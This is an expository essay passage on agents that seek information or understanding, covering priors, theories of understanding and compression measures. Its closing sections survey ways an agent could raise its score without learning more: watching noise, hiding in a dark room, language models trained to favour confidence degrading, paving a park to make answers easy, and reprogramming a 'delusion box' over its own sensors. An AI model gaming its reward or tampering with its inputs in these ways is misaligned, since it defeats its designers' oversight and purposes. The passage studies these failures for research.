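In one version, the agent knew the layout of the maze and was uncertain only about which of the 100 positions held the dispenser. Once the first payout revealed its position, every action had an expected information gain of zero, so the information-seeking agent wandered at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser because its payouts were the only thing in the maze they couldn't predict. They knew the payout rate, so they expected 0.81 bits of entropy from each step there.

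In another version, the agent also had to learn where the walls were, how many dispensers there were and how often each gave a reward. In the run that Aslanides and colleagues show, the information-seeking agent had found the dispenser by step 36 but kept exploring, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still learning from tiles it had already visited, because each visit improved its estimate of how often that tile gave a reward. On average, it explored considerably more than the entropy-seeking agents, whereas in the first version it had explored only slightly more.

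The second version couldn't store an explicit list of hypotheses, because even a maze of 6 by 6 tiles, each either wall or floor, has 2³⁶ possible layouts, or about 70 billion. Instead, the agent kept separate beliefs about each tile. Yet if all the layouts are equally likely, the agent has only 36 bits to learn, because information gain is measured on a logarithmic scale.

### An infinite amount to learn

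The entropy of the universal prior is infinite. For each step *k*, there are worlds in which the lamp flashes red for the last time at step *k*, whatever the agent does, and green forever after. The first *k* − 1 flashes can have any colors, so there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ such worlds. A program for one of them has to contain *k* and the list of colors, which takes about *k* + 2 log₂ *k* bits. Up to a constant factor, each world then has a weight of at least 2⁻ᵏ/*k*², and the whole group at least 1/*k*². Identifying one world in the group takes about *k* bits, so the group adds at least about *k* × 1/*k*² = 1/*k* bits to the entropy. Over all values of *k*, these contributions add up to at least about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

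This undermines the definition of information gain as a fall in entropy. After any finite history, infinitely many of these worlds are still possible and the agent's entropy is still infinite. The fall in entropy is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so under the universal prior no history gets a score and the goal fails the first of the four conditions. The divergence that Cohen and colleagues use doesn't have this problem. A hypothesis's weight can grow by a factor of at most 1/ξ(*h*), where ξ(*h*) is the probability the mixture gave to the observations in history *h*. The gain is therefore at most −log₂ ξ(*h*) bits, which is always finite.

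The second condition is harder to meet because of the same problem as with the two libraries. The agent's total expected gain is infinite if it just watches the lamp forever, so also running clever experiments can't increase it.

One remedy is to assume a finite lifetime, as Leike and Hutter do. The expected gain from an observation is at most its entropy, so a lamp with two colors can provide at most 1 bit per step on average, and an agent that lives for 1,000 steps can expect at most 1,000 bits. But the agent then gives no weight to anything it could learn after its last step.

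Discounting avoids a fixed end by making later information count for less. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, the expected total for the lamp is at most 100 bits. But discounting makes the agent impatient. If it could build a telescope in 500 steps and then learn 50 bits about the stars, those bits would be worth only 0.33 bits to it now. It would rather press a lever that gives 0.4 bits now, even if that kept it from building the telescope.

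Cohen and colleagues change the prior instead. They give each world a weight proportional to

$$2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)},$$

where ε is any positive number. The entropy is then finite, because the weight of the worlds with late red flashes now shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. No discount on information is needed, but complex worlds become even less probable than before. If ε is 0.1, the weight of a world with a 1,000-bit program falls by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰ relative to the simplest worlds. Mathematics doesn't favor any particular lifetime, discount rate or ε, so the designer has to choose.

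### What the agent eventually learns

Leike and Hutter report that both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable worlds, meaning that the value of the agent's policy converges to the best possible value. Orseau had proved this property for his 2011 agent under certain assumptions about how far ahead it looks. Orseau and colleagues proved a more informative result about the information-seeking agent: it learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, in random worlds as well as deterministic ones.

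Agents that maximize reward generally don't learn this. AIXI eventually predicts how much reward its own policy will bring, but if it keeps pulling a lever that gives a fairly high reward, it may never find out that another lever gives a higher one. The reason the information-seeking agent does better is easiest to see when the prior has finite entropy and gives some weight to the true world. Cohen and colleagues use a similar argument for their agent, which maximizes reward but explores more often when it expects to learn more.

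1. *The agent runs out of things to learn.* The total expected gain is finite, so the gain that the agent can still expect from its best policy tends to zero.
2. *Other policies have nothing more to offer.* The agent already follows the policy with the highest expected gain. The gain it could expect from any other course of action must therefore tend to zero as well.
3. *Its predictions become correct for all of them.* Expected gain is a weighted sum of divergences, none of which is negative, so the true world's contribution also tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the weight of the true world almost certainly doesn't. Its divergence from the mixture must therefore vanish, which means that the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities.

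The argument covers courses of action of any fixed length, but it doesn't show that the agent will identify the true world. The agent may never be able to rule out a world in which the left lever stops working after a trillion pulls. The argument also sets no limit on how long learning takes. Cohen and colleagues say they would like to bound how much their agent loses while it learns, but haven't yet.

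Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, so it ignores a coin it knows to be fair. If it doesn't yet know whether the coin is fair, it watches the coin for a while and then stops.

Their third result is that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Suppose one door leads to a dark, silent cell with no way out. An agent that knows this won't go in while it can still learn something elsewhere, because it expects to learn nothing in the cell. But an agent can avoid only the traps it has reason to expect. Suppose it thinks another door is equally likely to lead to such a cell or to an empty cupboard, and it has 10 bits left to learn in the room. If it opens the door at once, it gains 1 bit by finding out which, but has only an even chance of learning the rest, for an expected total of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 bits. If it studies the room first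 and opens the door last, it expects 11 bits. A patient agent will therefore leave the door until last, but it will still open it to gain the final bit, because by then it has nothing else to learn.

### How much depends on the hypotheses

Information gain about the world makes sense only for an agent that has hypotheses about the world, and not every capable agent does. Lee (2026) proved that an agent called AIQI eventually acts almost optimally in a very wide range of worlds, although it learns only to predict how much reward its actions will bring. A designer would have to give AIQI a model of its surroundings before telling it to maximize what it knows about them.

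If an agent does have hypotheses, the results about what it learns assume that one of them is true. Suppose the left lever gives green exactly half the time, but the agent considers only hypothesis A, that it gives green 80% of the time, and hypothesis B, that it gives green 20% of the time. Each green flash multiplies the odds in favor of A by four, and each red flash divides them by four. After 100 pulls, one color will typically be ahead by about eight flashes. The agent will then give odds of about 65,000 to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis, and its information gain will be almost one bit, the most it could gain. If it keeps pulling, it will switch between the two false hypotheses forever and be nearly certain of one or the other most of the time.

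The universal prior greatly reduces this risk, because the true world only has to be computable. But each suitable programming language has its own universal prior. Any such language can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching languages changes a world's Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of that program. Even so, if the translator is 100 bits long, the world's weight can change by a factor of about 10³⁰. A theory can be much simpler to state in one language than in another, just as "Minnesotan" weather is a simple idea in one vocabulary and a compound in another.

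The prior affects both the agent's score and what it chooses to study. If the agent starts out assigning hypothesis A a probability of 0.999, it can expect to gain no more than 0.011 bits by investigating the lever, even if B is true, so it will investigate almost anything else first. It should eventually run out of more informative options and test the lever, so this kind of bad prior delays learning but doesn't prevent it. Reward-seeking agents are more vulnerable. *AIXIjs* notes that a "dogmatic" prior can make AIXI perform arbitrarily badly. Such a prior can make it believe that departing from some policy will probably ruin it forever, and as long as that policy gives tolerable reward, it never learns otherwise. An information-seeking agent that feared a permanent blackout would face the same choice as the one at the unknown door. It would put off the risky action, but its reason for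 caution would fade as it ran out of other things to learn.

Even if everyone agreed on what the agent should predict, its information gain would still depend on how the designer formulated its hypotheses. Suppose a tossed coin is hidden under a cup. The designer could give the agent two hypotheses, "the coin shows heads" and "the coin shows tails", with a probability of one half each. Lifting the cup would then provide 1 bit of information. Alternatively, the designer could give it a single hypothesis, "the coin will show heads or tails with equal probability when someone first lifts the cup, and the same side from then on". Lifting the cup would then provide no information, because the agent was already certain of its only hypothesis. Both agents give the same probability to every sequence of observations, whatever they do, so they would make the same bets and be surprised by the same things,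 even though only the first has learned anything by this measure.

The universal prior doesn't settle this, because its hypotheses include all three worlds. How much an agent learns by lifting the cup depends on how the prior divides its weight between the two definite hypotheses and the random one, and that division depends on the programming language.

How much information an agent gains from an observation depends on which hypotheses its designer gives it. A random seven-digit number contains about 23 bits, so a phone directory of a thousand numbers contains about 23,000. If every possible directory is a separate hypothesis and all are equally likely, an agent gains more than forty times as much information by reading the directory as it could by discovering a law of nature it had given a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. But if a single hypothesis covers all the directories and treats the numbers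 as random, the agent learns nothing about its hypotheses by reading one. A designer can therefore make the agent seek laws and ignore accidental facts by giving it separate hypotheses only for different laws and leaving everything else to chance. The agent would then also ignore the history of its planet, unless the designer gave it separate hypotheses for different histories too.

*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposes a measure that uses rewards to determine which facts matter. Unlike information gain, exploration potential takes into account how rewards depend on the agent's actions. Leike shows that meeting his criterion for enough exploration is necessary and sufficient for an agent to learn to act optimally in every world it considers possible. An agent judged by this criterion could skip the phone directory if no reward depended on it. But the measure requires a reward, so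 knowledge is again only a means to something else.

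## Does understanding add something to prediction?

A successful information-seeking agent can predict the results of any course of action. Whether it also understands its world depends on whether understanding involves more than accurate prediction. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that makes non-trivial predictions that are always true. They think it would have a huge impact on science but leave scientists unsatisfied, because scientists also want to understand.

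The philosopher Carl Hempel regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of science, a feeling that bad explanations can produce as easily as good ones. If he was right, a designer could simply maximize predictive accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. People often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, for example, when they don't.

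Some of what the oracle seems to lack may just be further predictive ability. LOOK-UP can't predict how far an object falls in a time that isn't in its table, but EQUATION can. Chen and colleagues also describe a system that learned from taxi routes and predicted routes well, even though its predictions implied an impossible street layout. Researchers found the flaw by examining sequences of predictions, so a broad enough test of prediction can expose some failures of understanding.

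*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats the breadth and precision of people's predictions as a rough measure of how much they understand. It doesn't equate prediction with understanding, because someone can predict what an object will do without being able to explain why. *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) argues that even ideal understanding doesn't require novel predictions.

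### What depends on what

A barometer helps predict storms, but pushing its needle down won't bring rain. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that the objects of understanding are primarily causal and other dependence relations in the world, not statements. In later work, he compares the grasp of these relations to a map on which arrows connect variables. On a map of the weather, arrows run from air pressure to the needle and to rain, but none runs from the needle to rain. Someone who understands the weather can imagine changing one variable and work out which others would change.

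An agent that acts could find out about the needle by pushing it, but there are some dependencies it can't test by acting. Suppose two theories make the same predictions about everything the agent could ever observe, but different predictions about how high the tides would be if the moon were twice as heavy. The agent can't gain any information about which theory is right. On Grimm's account, an agent with the right theory would still understand tides better.

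*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of such abilities. Some questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron, and others ask for explanations. What-if questions ask, for instance, how a weight on a spring would move if the spring were stiffer or broke. An agent's score is its number of correct answers, with some questions counting more than others, but experts have to supply the questions and decide how much each one counts, as they did for accuracy scores. They also have to know how the tides would change before they can mark the answer about the heavier moon.

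Jonathan Kvanvig holds that to understand a subject is to grasp how the pieces of information one has about it explain and bear on one another. He requires the information to be mostly true, but he allows that the person may have acquired it by luck. He imagines a reader with dyslexia whose misreadings of an inaccurate book about the Comanche happen to correct every error, and he holds that this reader could understand the subject. Grimm and Pritchard think understanding can't come from that kind of luck.

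A designer could follow either view, because a history contains evidence of how the agent got its information. Measuring the connections is harder. Counting them fails for much the same reason as counting truths, because an agent could add trivial ones forever. For example, "p and q" is logically connected to both p and q. The designer would need a way to tell explanations from such links.

### Useful falsehoods and intelligible theories

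Elgin's *Models in Scientific Understanding* describes understanding as a network of commitments that a person endorses on reflection, and that responds to evidence and supports further inferences. Some of the commitments can be false, like the ideal gas law's assumption that molecules exert no forces on one another at a distance. Someone who tracked every molecule could predict the gas's behavior more accurately, but Elgin (2022) argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that too much information hides patterns. She thinks that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models.

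If Elgin is right, a measure of understanding must sometimes rank a false model above a true one. The designer would need to know how much accuracy to give up for a clearer pattern, and Elgin gives no fixed rule for this because she judges each commitment by its place in the whole network of commitments.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) reply in *Idealizations and Understanding* that falsehoods have no epistemic value in themselves, even if they are useful in other ways. Michael Strevens's analysis of the gas law suggests how this could be so. In his analysis, the false assumption that long-range forces are zero conveys the truth that these forces make no difference to the behavior the law explains. A designer could reward an agent for knowing that truth.

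In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) argues that the crucial condition for understanding is that a theory be intelligible to the scientists who use it, not that it be true. A theory passes his test if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a physicist can see without solving any equations that heating a gas in a sealed container will raise its pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder. Which theories pass depends on the context, and *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) argues that a theory's intelligibility can change over time.

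To apply this test to a machine, a designer has to decide whose skills count. If the theory must be intelligible to the machine, the designer could limit its computing time and score its answers to qualitative questions. A higher limit would then raise the score even if the machine had learned nothing new. If the theory must be intelligible to people, the machine has to teach it. Krenn and colleagues would credit a machine with understanding if a referee could find no difference in quality between its explanations and its human student's. Barman and colleagues object that teacher and student might be equally wrong. They would test the student before and after the lesson, and test the teacher separately.

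### Four tests

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so a claim about how much a system understands is incomplete without a target. An account of understanding can consider a system's history or subjective experience as well as its internal model and abilities.

Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues propose in *About Understanding* that an agent understands a phenomenon to the extent that its models capture the phenomenon's parts and the relations among them. They treat four abilities, each scored from 0 to 1, as evidence of understanding. *Evaluating Understanding*, by Bieger and Thórisson, illustrates tests of these abilities with an electronic circuit that adds three binary digits.

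1. *Prediction.* The agent works out the state of one part of the circuit from the states of others. Thórisson and colleagues consider this the crudest evidence, because correlations are sometimes enough.
2. *Goal achievement.* The agent has to switch one output on before a deadline while keeping another part of the circuit off. This usually takes knowledge of causes, although an agent may find a trick that works without it.
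3. *Explanation.* An AND gate is on only when both its inputs are on. Suppose one input has been on all along and the other has just come on. An agent that understands why the gate came on will point to the input that changed.
4. *Re-creation.* The agent has to build an OR gate, which is on when at least one input is on, from an AND gate and three NOT gates, which reverse their input.

An agent that had only memorized the circuit's behavior would probably fail some of these tests. But the tests produce four scores, and an agent needs a single number to maximize. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on prediction, 0.9 on goals, 0.3 on explanation and 0.2 on re-creation, while another scores 0.6 on all four. The second has the higher total, 2.4 to 2.3, but if prediction counts double, the first leads by 3.2 to 3.0. Thórisson and colleagues describe understanding as multidimensional, which leaves the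 designer to decide how to weight the scores.

Accounts that equate understanding with abilities allow it to be scored once someone has chosen the target, the questions and the weights. Grimm's account does too, if answers to what-if questions are used as a proxy for the map of dependencies. Understanding is harder to score on Kvanvig's and Elgin's accounts because it depends on how coherent a whole body of information or commitments is, and there is no agreed unit of coherence.

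### Understanding as compression

Bieger and Thórisson suggest testing re-creation by asking an agent for shorter and shorter explanations. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, bases his account of understanding on this idea. Just after cramming for an exam, his logic students might be able to recite a 20- or 30-step proof that he couldn't. But he can reconstruct the proof from a few rules and strategies, while a student who had only memorized it would be stuck after forgetting one step. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description.

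This definition involves two quantities, the ratio of useful bits to description length and the number of bits saved, and they can rank people differently. Suppose one person generates 1,000 useful bits from a description of 100 bits, and another generates 5,000 from a description of 1,000. The first has the higher ratio (10 versus 5), but the second saves more bits (4,000 versus 900).

Wilkenfeld also relies on human limitations. A computer could shorten a proof by exploiting repeated symbols, which has little to do with understanding it. He replies that people couldn't realistically store a proof that way, but a machine could, so his reply doesn't help someone designing one. *Compressing Graphs* combines his idea with Grimm's by treating the content of understanding as a compressible graph. A designer might similarly measure only the length of the agent's map of dependencies.

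Wilkenfeld measures length with a two-part code. One part states a general rule, and the other records whatever the rule leaves open about the data. If the rule assigns probabilities, the second part is about as long as the rule's total logarithmic penalty. The total length is therefore a prediction score plus the length of the rule.

This can favor EQUATION over LOOK-UP even when LOOK-UP predicts better. Suppose LOOK-UP's table holds 1,000 distances at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits. The equation might take 200 bits, plus 5 bits per distance to correct for air resistance, for a total of 5,200 bits.

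### A pattern, pi and a million coin flips

A string *x*, like a world, has a Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program:

$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}.$$

Here |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits, and *U* is the programming language it is written in. Consider three strings of a million bits each: 0101… repeated, the first million binary digits of pi, and a record of a million fair coin flips. In an ordinary programming language, a program of about 150 bits can print the repeated pattern, and one of about 1,000 bits can print the digits of pi. Printing the coin flips almost certainly takes a program of about a million bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so there are too few programs shorter than 999,990 bits to print even one in a thousand of the possible records.

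Total compressed length doesn't measure understanding, whether an agent tries to minimize it or maximize it. An agent that preferred histories with short descriptions would seek out a repetitive world, and one that preferred long descriptions would watch coin flips. Kolmogorov complexity is also a property of the string, not the observer, so it is the same for someone who recognizes the digits of pi as for someone who takes them for noise.

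The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber rewards an agent for changes in how well it can compress what it has seen. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, equates the interestingness of data with the rate at which the observer learns to compress them. If the agent's old model encodes its history *h* in *L*ₒₗ𝒹(*h*) bits and its new model encodes the same history in *L*ₙₑ𝓌(*h*) bits, its reward is

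$$L_{\text{old}}(h)-L_{\text{new}}(h).$$

An agent that has stored a million digits of pi as if they were random saves about 999,000 bits when it discovers the rule that generates them. Random data, such as coin flips or static, offers no savings, so the agent has no reason to watch it. A repeated pattern offers no further savings once the agent has noticed it. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) extends the idea to music, art and jokes.

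Unlike information gain, compression progress can come from thought alone. An agent with unlimited computing power and a universal prior would recognize the digits of pi after seeing a few thousand at most, but a more limited agent could have them for years before it found the rule that generates them. This fits how we ordinarily think of understanding, since people often come to understand something by thinking again about facts they already had.

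However, the reward depends heavily on when the agent notices the repeated pattern. The rule for the pattern takes about 150 bits to state, so an agent that notices it after 200 bits of data saves about 50 bits, while one that notices it after a million saves nearly a million. Both end up understanding the pattern equally well. A computer can calculate compression progress, but the result describes an episode of learning, not how much the agent understands at the end.

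### Separating structure from noise

A designer could instead measure how much structure there is to understand in the agent's history. Moshe Koppel's measure, sophistication, is roughly the length of the rule in the shortest two-part code, not counting the part that records noise.

Suppose a room has a thousand levers, each of which flashes green either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent pulls each one a thousand times. The rule must state each lever's rate, which takes 1,000 bits if the rates are random. Recording the million flashes takes about 0.72 bits each, or about 722,000 more bits. The following table compares this history with the three strings, using approximate figures.

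| String of a million bits | Rule (bits) | Noise (bits) | Steps needed to print it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… | 150 | 0 | millions |
| Digits of pi | 1,000 | 0 | a trillion |
| Coin flips | 100 | 1,000,000 | millions |
| Thousand levers | 1,000 | 722,000 | millions |

Sophistication rightly gives the coin flips a low score, but it scores pi no higher than the levers, whose rule is just a list, like a telephone directory. The score also depends on what counts as a rule. If any program is allowed, the rule can be "run the following program for at most a trillion trillion steps", and the rest of the description counts as noise. The total length hardly changes, but the rule becomes very short for every string in the table. The designer therefore has to restrict which programs count as rules, just as the designer of an information-seeking agent has to choose its hypotheses.

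Charles Bennett's logical depth is the time a string's shortest program takes to print it, with some allowance for slightly longer programs. The pattern and the coin flips are shallow, because their programs do little except print. Pi is deeper, because a simple program needs about a trillion steps to compute a million digits. A somewhat longer program can be much faster, so the depth depends on the allowance.

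Depth distinguishes pi from the thousand levers, but it measures the computation needed to produce a string, not how well anyone understands it. If a program scrambled a million zeros a trillion times by a fixed procedure, the result would probably be deep too, but there would be nothing to understand about it except how it was made.

### Why nobody can compute the shortest description

Kolmogorov complexity, sophistication and logical depth are all defined in terms of the shortest description of a string, and no program can find the length of that description for every string.

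1. *Build a search.* A second program goes through all strings in order of length, uses the first program to compute the complexity of each, and prints the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer.
2. *Measure the search program.* It consists of the first program, a few instructions and the number one million, so it might be 11,000 bits long.
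3. *Compare.* A program of 11,000 bits has printed a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

If the first program were longer, a target larger than a million would lead to the same contradiction, because writing down a larger number takes very few extra bits.

A computer can still approach the answer from above by running all programs in parallel and keeping track of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. Its estimate will eventually be right, so Kolmogorov complexity is limit computable. But the computer generally can't tell when the estimate is right, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the string.

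The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to show that proofs can't fill the gap. Take a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can list, and assume that it proves only truths. Suppose a 10,000-bit program lists the proofs. With another 1,000 bits of instructions, it could stop at the first proof that some particular string has a complexity above a million bits, and print that string. An 11,000-bit program would then have printed a string that takes more than a million bits to print. That is a contradiction, so the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a million bits.

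The same reasoning works for any target above roughly 11,000 bits. All but finitely many strings have complexity above that limit. The system can prove the exact complexity of only finitely many strings, all with complexity below about that limit. We can be almost certain that a million coin flips have no short description, but the system can't prove it. Similarly, an agent can show that a short theory exists by writing one down, but it generally can't prove that there is no shorter one.

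### The choice of language

As with worlds, switching from one suitable programming language *U* to another, *V*, changes a string's complexity by at most *c*, the length of the longer translation program between them:

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c.$$

Wilkenfeld considers the choice of language fairly unimportant if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. This is right for large differences in complexity. If *c* is 1,000 bits, the digits of pi are far simpler than the coin flips in both languages. But a language with a one-word command for pi would rank the digits of pi as simpler than 0101…, reversing their order much as a change of vocabulary did with the weather forecasts.

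The constant matters most when two theories predict equally well, which is when a measure of understanding would have to add something to prediction. If a law of nature shortens an agent's records by a billion bits, a 1,000-bit translation program can't cancel the gain. But if two theories fit the records equally well, the noise takes the same number of bits under both. One theory can then score better only because its rule is shorter, perhaps by 200 bits, and in a different language the other rule could be shorter. Compression therefore yields a number without a list of questions, but whatever that number adds to prediction depends on the language the designer chooses.

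## Could an agent raise its score without understanding more?

The measures so far compute a score from an agent's history or beliefs, but the agent's own actions help produce that history. The agent chooses what to observe, it can change the facts it has beliefs about, and a physical machine might alter its own sensors or memory. Any of these could raise its score faster than learning does.

### Watching noise

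Programmers often get an agent to explore by training it to predict its next observation and giving it more reward the larger its errors are. Familiar places then stop yielding reward, so the agent moves on to new ones. But a television that shows static never becomes predictable, so the agent can keep earning reward by watching it. Schmidhuber discussed this in 1991, and researchers have called it the noisy-TV problem since experiments by Yuri Burda and colleagues in 2018.

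In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) instead rewarded learning progress, the amount by which an agent's errors shrink when it updates its predictive model. An agent makes no such progress by watching static. One of their tests used a simulated car in a valley, with an extra control that freezes the car and fills the agent's view with random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. The table below gives averages over five runs for three of the seven rewards they compared.

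| Reward | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Error in predicting what the agent can control | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning progress did best under noise, but four of the other rewards led to more exploration when there was no noise. The last reward in the table ignores whatever the agent can't control. This presumably didn't help because the agent could itself switch on the noise.

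Rewarding an agent for surprise can be worse than giving it no reward. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trained agents to play Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code of colored pegs. With reliable feedback, a surprise-seeking agent did about as well as one trained directly to find the code. The researchers then corrupted the feedback: they picked one color in each game and treated any peg of that color in a guess as a random color. With this feedback, the surprise-seeking agent did worse than one that guessed at random. In another test, agents chose where to measure an unknown surface, and the measurements were noisier in some places than others. As training went on, the surprise-seeking agent's reward rose while its measurements revealed less and less about the surface.

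Elmoznino and colleagues propose a reward that compares how well a model predicts all later observations with and without the current one. Agents with this reward also did well in the noisy tests. The reward approaches information gain in long runs if each result depends only on the agent's latest action and the unknown facts, as with the levers. But in most worlds, actions have lasting effects. Seeing where a ball is now helps an agent predict where it will be next, even if the agent already knows the laws of motion, so the agent can be rewarded for observations that reveal nothing about how the world works. The researchers proved that, for worlds with both noise and lasting effects, no reward calculated from finitely many of the model's predictions always matches information gain on average.

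### Staying where nothing happens

Suppose the agent in the lever room tries to minimize its logarithmic penalty for predicting the next observation. Even after it learns that the left lever gives green 80% of the time, it expects a penalty of 0.72 bits per pull. In a dark, silent cell its penalty would be zero, so it goes in and stays there. Orseau similarly says in the MIRI interview that an agent that wants to be able to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where it observes the same thing whatever it does.

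This is the "dark-room problem", which critics first raised against a theory in neuroscience that living things act to minimize their long-run surprise. Defenders of the theory reply that an animal's body gives it expectations, for example that it will eat, and an empty room would violate them. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) note in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* that this reply doesn't apply to a reward without preferences. They describe a surprise-minimizing program called SMiRL that avoids the problem only because its designers put it in worlds that keep changing regardless of what it does. A designer could give an agent an animal's expectations, but those expectations would act as a second goal.

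Language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, can raise their score by producing text that is easier to predict, without understanding more. Some researchers train them to reason by rewarding confidence, measured as low entropy in their predictions of the next piece of text. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model trained with this reward soon repeated the same character, whatever the prompt. But *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that the same kind of reward improved results on mathematics and science tests across several families of models.

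These results are compatible because a model's confident answers tend to be correct at first. A little training toward confidence can therefore help, but continued training can make the model confident in wrong answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that this training may eventually produce overconfidence and worse reasoning. Some methods reduce the risk by also checking the model's answers against correct ones.

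### Changing the facts

A designer could keep the agent out of the dark room by testing it on a fixed list of questions about the outside world. Suppose one question is how many blades of grass there are in Hyde Park. Counting them would take years, but the agent could pave the park in a few weeks and then answer "none" with complete confidence. The answer would be correct, so its Brier penalty would be zero. Similarly, an agent that had to forecast the weather, elections and the movements of birds would find this easier if the weather varied less and there were fewer elections and birds.

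The designer could instead ask how many blades of grass there were at noon on the day before the agent started. Paving the park would then destroy the evidence. The designer could also safely ask about the laws of physics, which no agent can change. But the designer would have to give up asking about the future or accept that the agent may simplify it.

An information-seeking agent has less reason to pave the park if its hypotheses describe whole worlds, including how each world would respond to every course of action. Paving the park would not rule out worlds with many blades of grass or worlds with few, and the agent could no longer find out which kind it was in.

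### False beliefs that pay

In some cases, an agent could make its beliefs more accurate overall by adopting one it knows to be false. Schwarz, in *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, quotes an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. There are more children in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, they will all come out to play. If she is certain that there is one, each child will roll a die and come out only on an even number.

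Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse. If Emily believes what she sees, the best she can do is assign a probability of one half to each of them, which gives her a total Brier penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she makes herself certain that the child in front of her isn't there, that belief adds a penalty of 1, but she can be certain, and right, about the ten in the summerhouse, so her total is 1.

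The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood, but a less extreme false belief could still raise Emily's score. If the children settled for Emily assigning a probability of 0.01 to there being a child in front of her, she would lose 6.6 bits from the false belief but avoid losing ten.

*Accuracy and the Imps* (2019) replies that the bribe doesn't really make Emily more accurate, because her false belief commits her to many other falsehoods. For example, she must believe the conjunction that there is no child in front of her and the first child from the summerhouse is coming out. If we count every proposition about which of the eleven children are playing and weight them equally, Emily's average Brier penalty is 0.5 if she takes the bribe and just under 0.25 if she doesn't. The reply works when all these propositions are scored, but an agent whose designer scores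 only the eleven simple beliefs will do better by taking the bribe.

Philosophers disagree about whether Emily may take the bribe. According to the *Counterfactualism Handout*, many prefer the norm that people should believe what is likely given their evidence. The handout defends a rival norm, which critics say would permit such bribes. A maximizing agent will respect the evidence only if its designer makes it do so. The simplest way is to have Bayes' rule determine the agent's beliefs, so that the agent chooses only its actions.

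### Creating secrets

An agent can also create new things to find out. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical machine that gets an internal reward for washing dirty clothes and soils clean ones so that it can wash them again. An agent that seeks information about the present state of the world could do something similar by repeatedly throwing a die. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "camping on a toy". Each time the agent looks at which face landed up, it gains log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Learning the order of a well-shuffled deck of cards provides about 226 bits.

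In the MIRI interview, Orseau says that knowledge can't be faked the way rewards can, because an agent already knows whatever it would put into the world. This is true of a message the agent writes to itself, but if it shuffles a deck, it doesn't know the new order of the cards and can learn it by looking. His information-seeking agent ignores fair dice and coins if its hypotheses leave out temporary facts, such as how a die landed. But a doctor's understanding of a patient includes the patient's temperature today, so the designer may want the hypotheses to include some temporary facts without rewarding the agent for creating more of them.

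### The delusion box

A machine could also interfere with its own sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program *d* for the box. The outside world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment, produces an observation *o*ᵉ, and the box turns it into the observation *o* that the agent receives:

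$$o_t=d(a_t,o^e_t).$$

The box starts by passing everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider which agents would reprogram it.

A reward-seeking agent would make the box show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. If its average reward without the box is *r*, it will do this once it believes the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds if *r* is 0.5. An agent with a goal such as "see the finished bridge" would make the box show a finished bridge. A prediction-seeking agent would make it show an easily predicted sequence, which has the same effect as staying in a dark room.

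Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it gains little from the box. Once it knows that the box exists, it learns nothing new from the display, which depends on a program the agent wrote. Information gain is also zero for an observation the agent was already certain of. Using the box also hides the outside world, where the agent still has things to learn.

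Ring and Orseau present these as informal arguments, not theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly applies to a version that already knows which world it is in, and they conclude only that it won't use the box consistently. Their agent is also the early kind that treats noise as information, so unlike the later information-seeking agent, it would have a reason to use a box that could draw on a source of noise.

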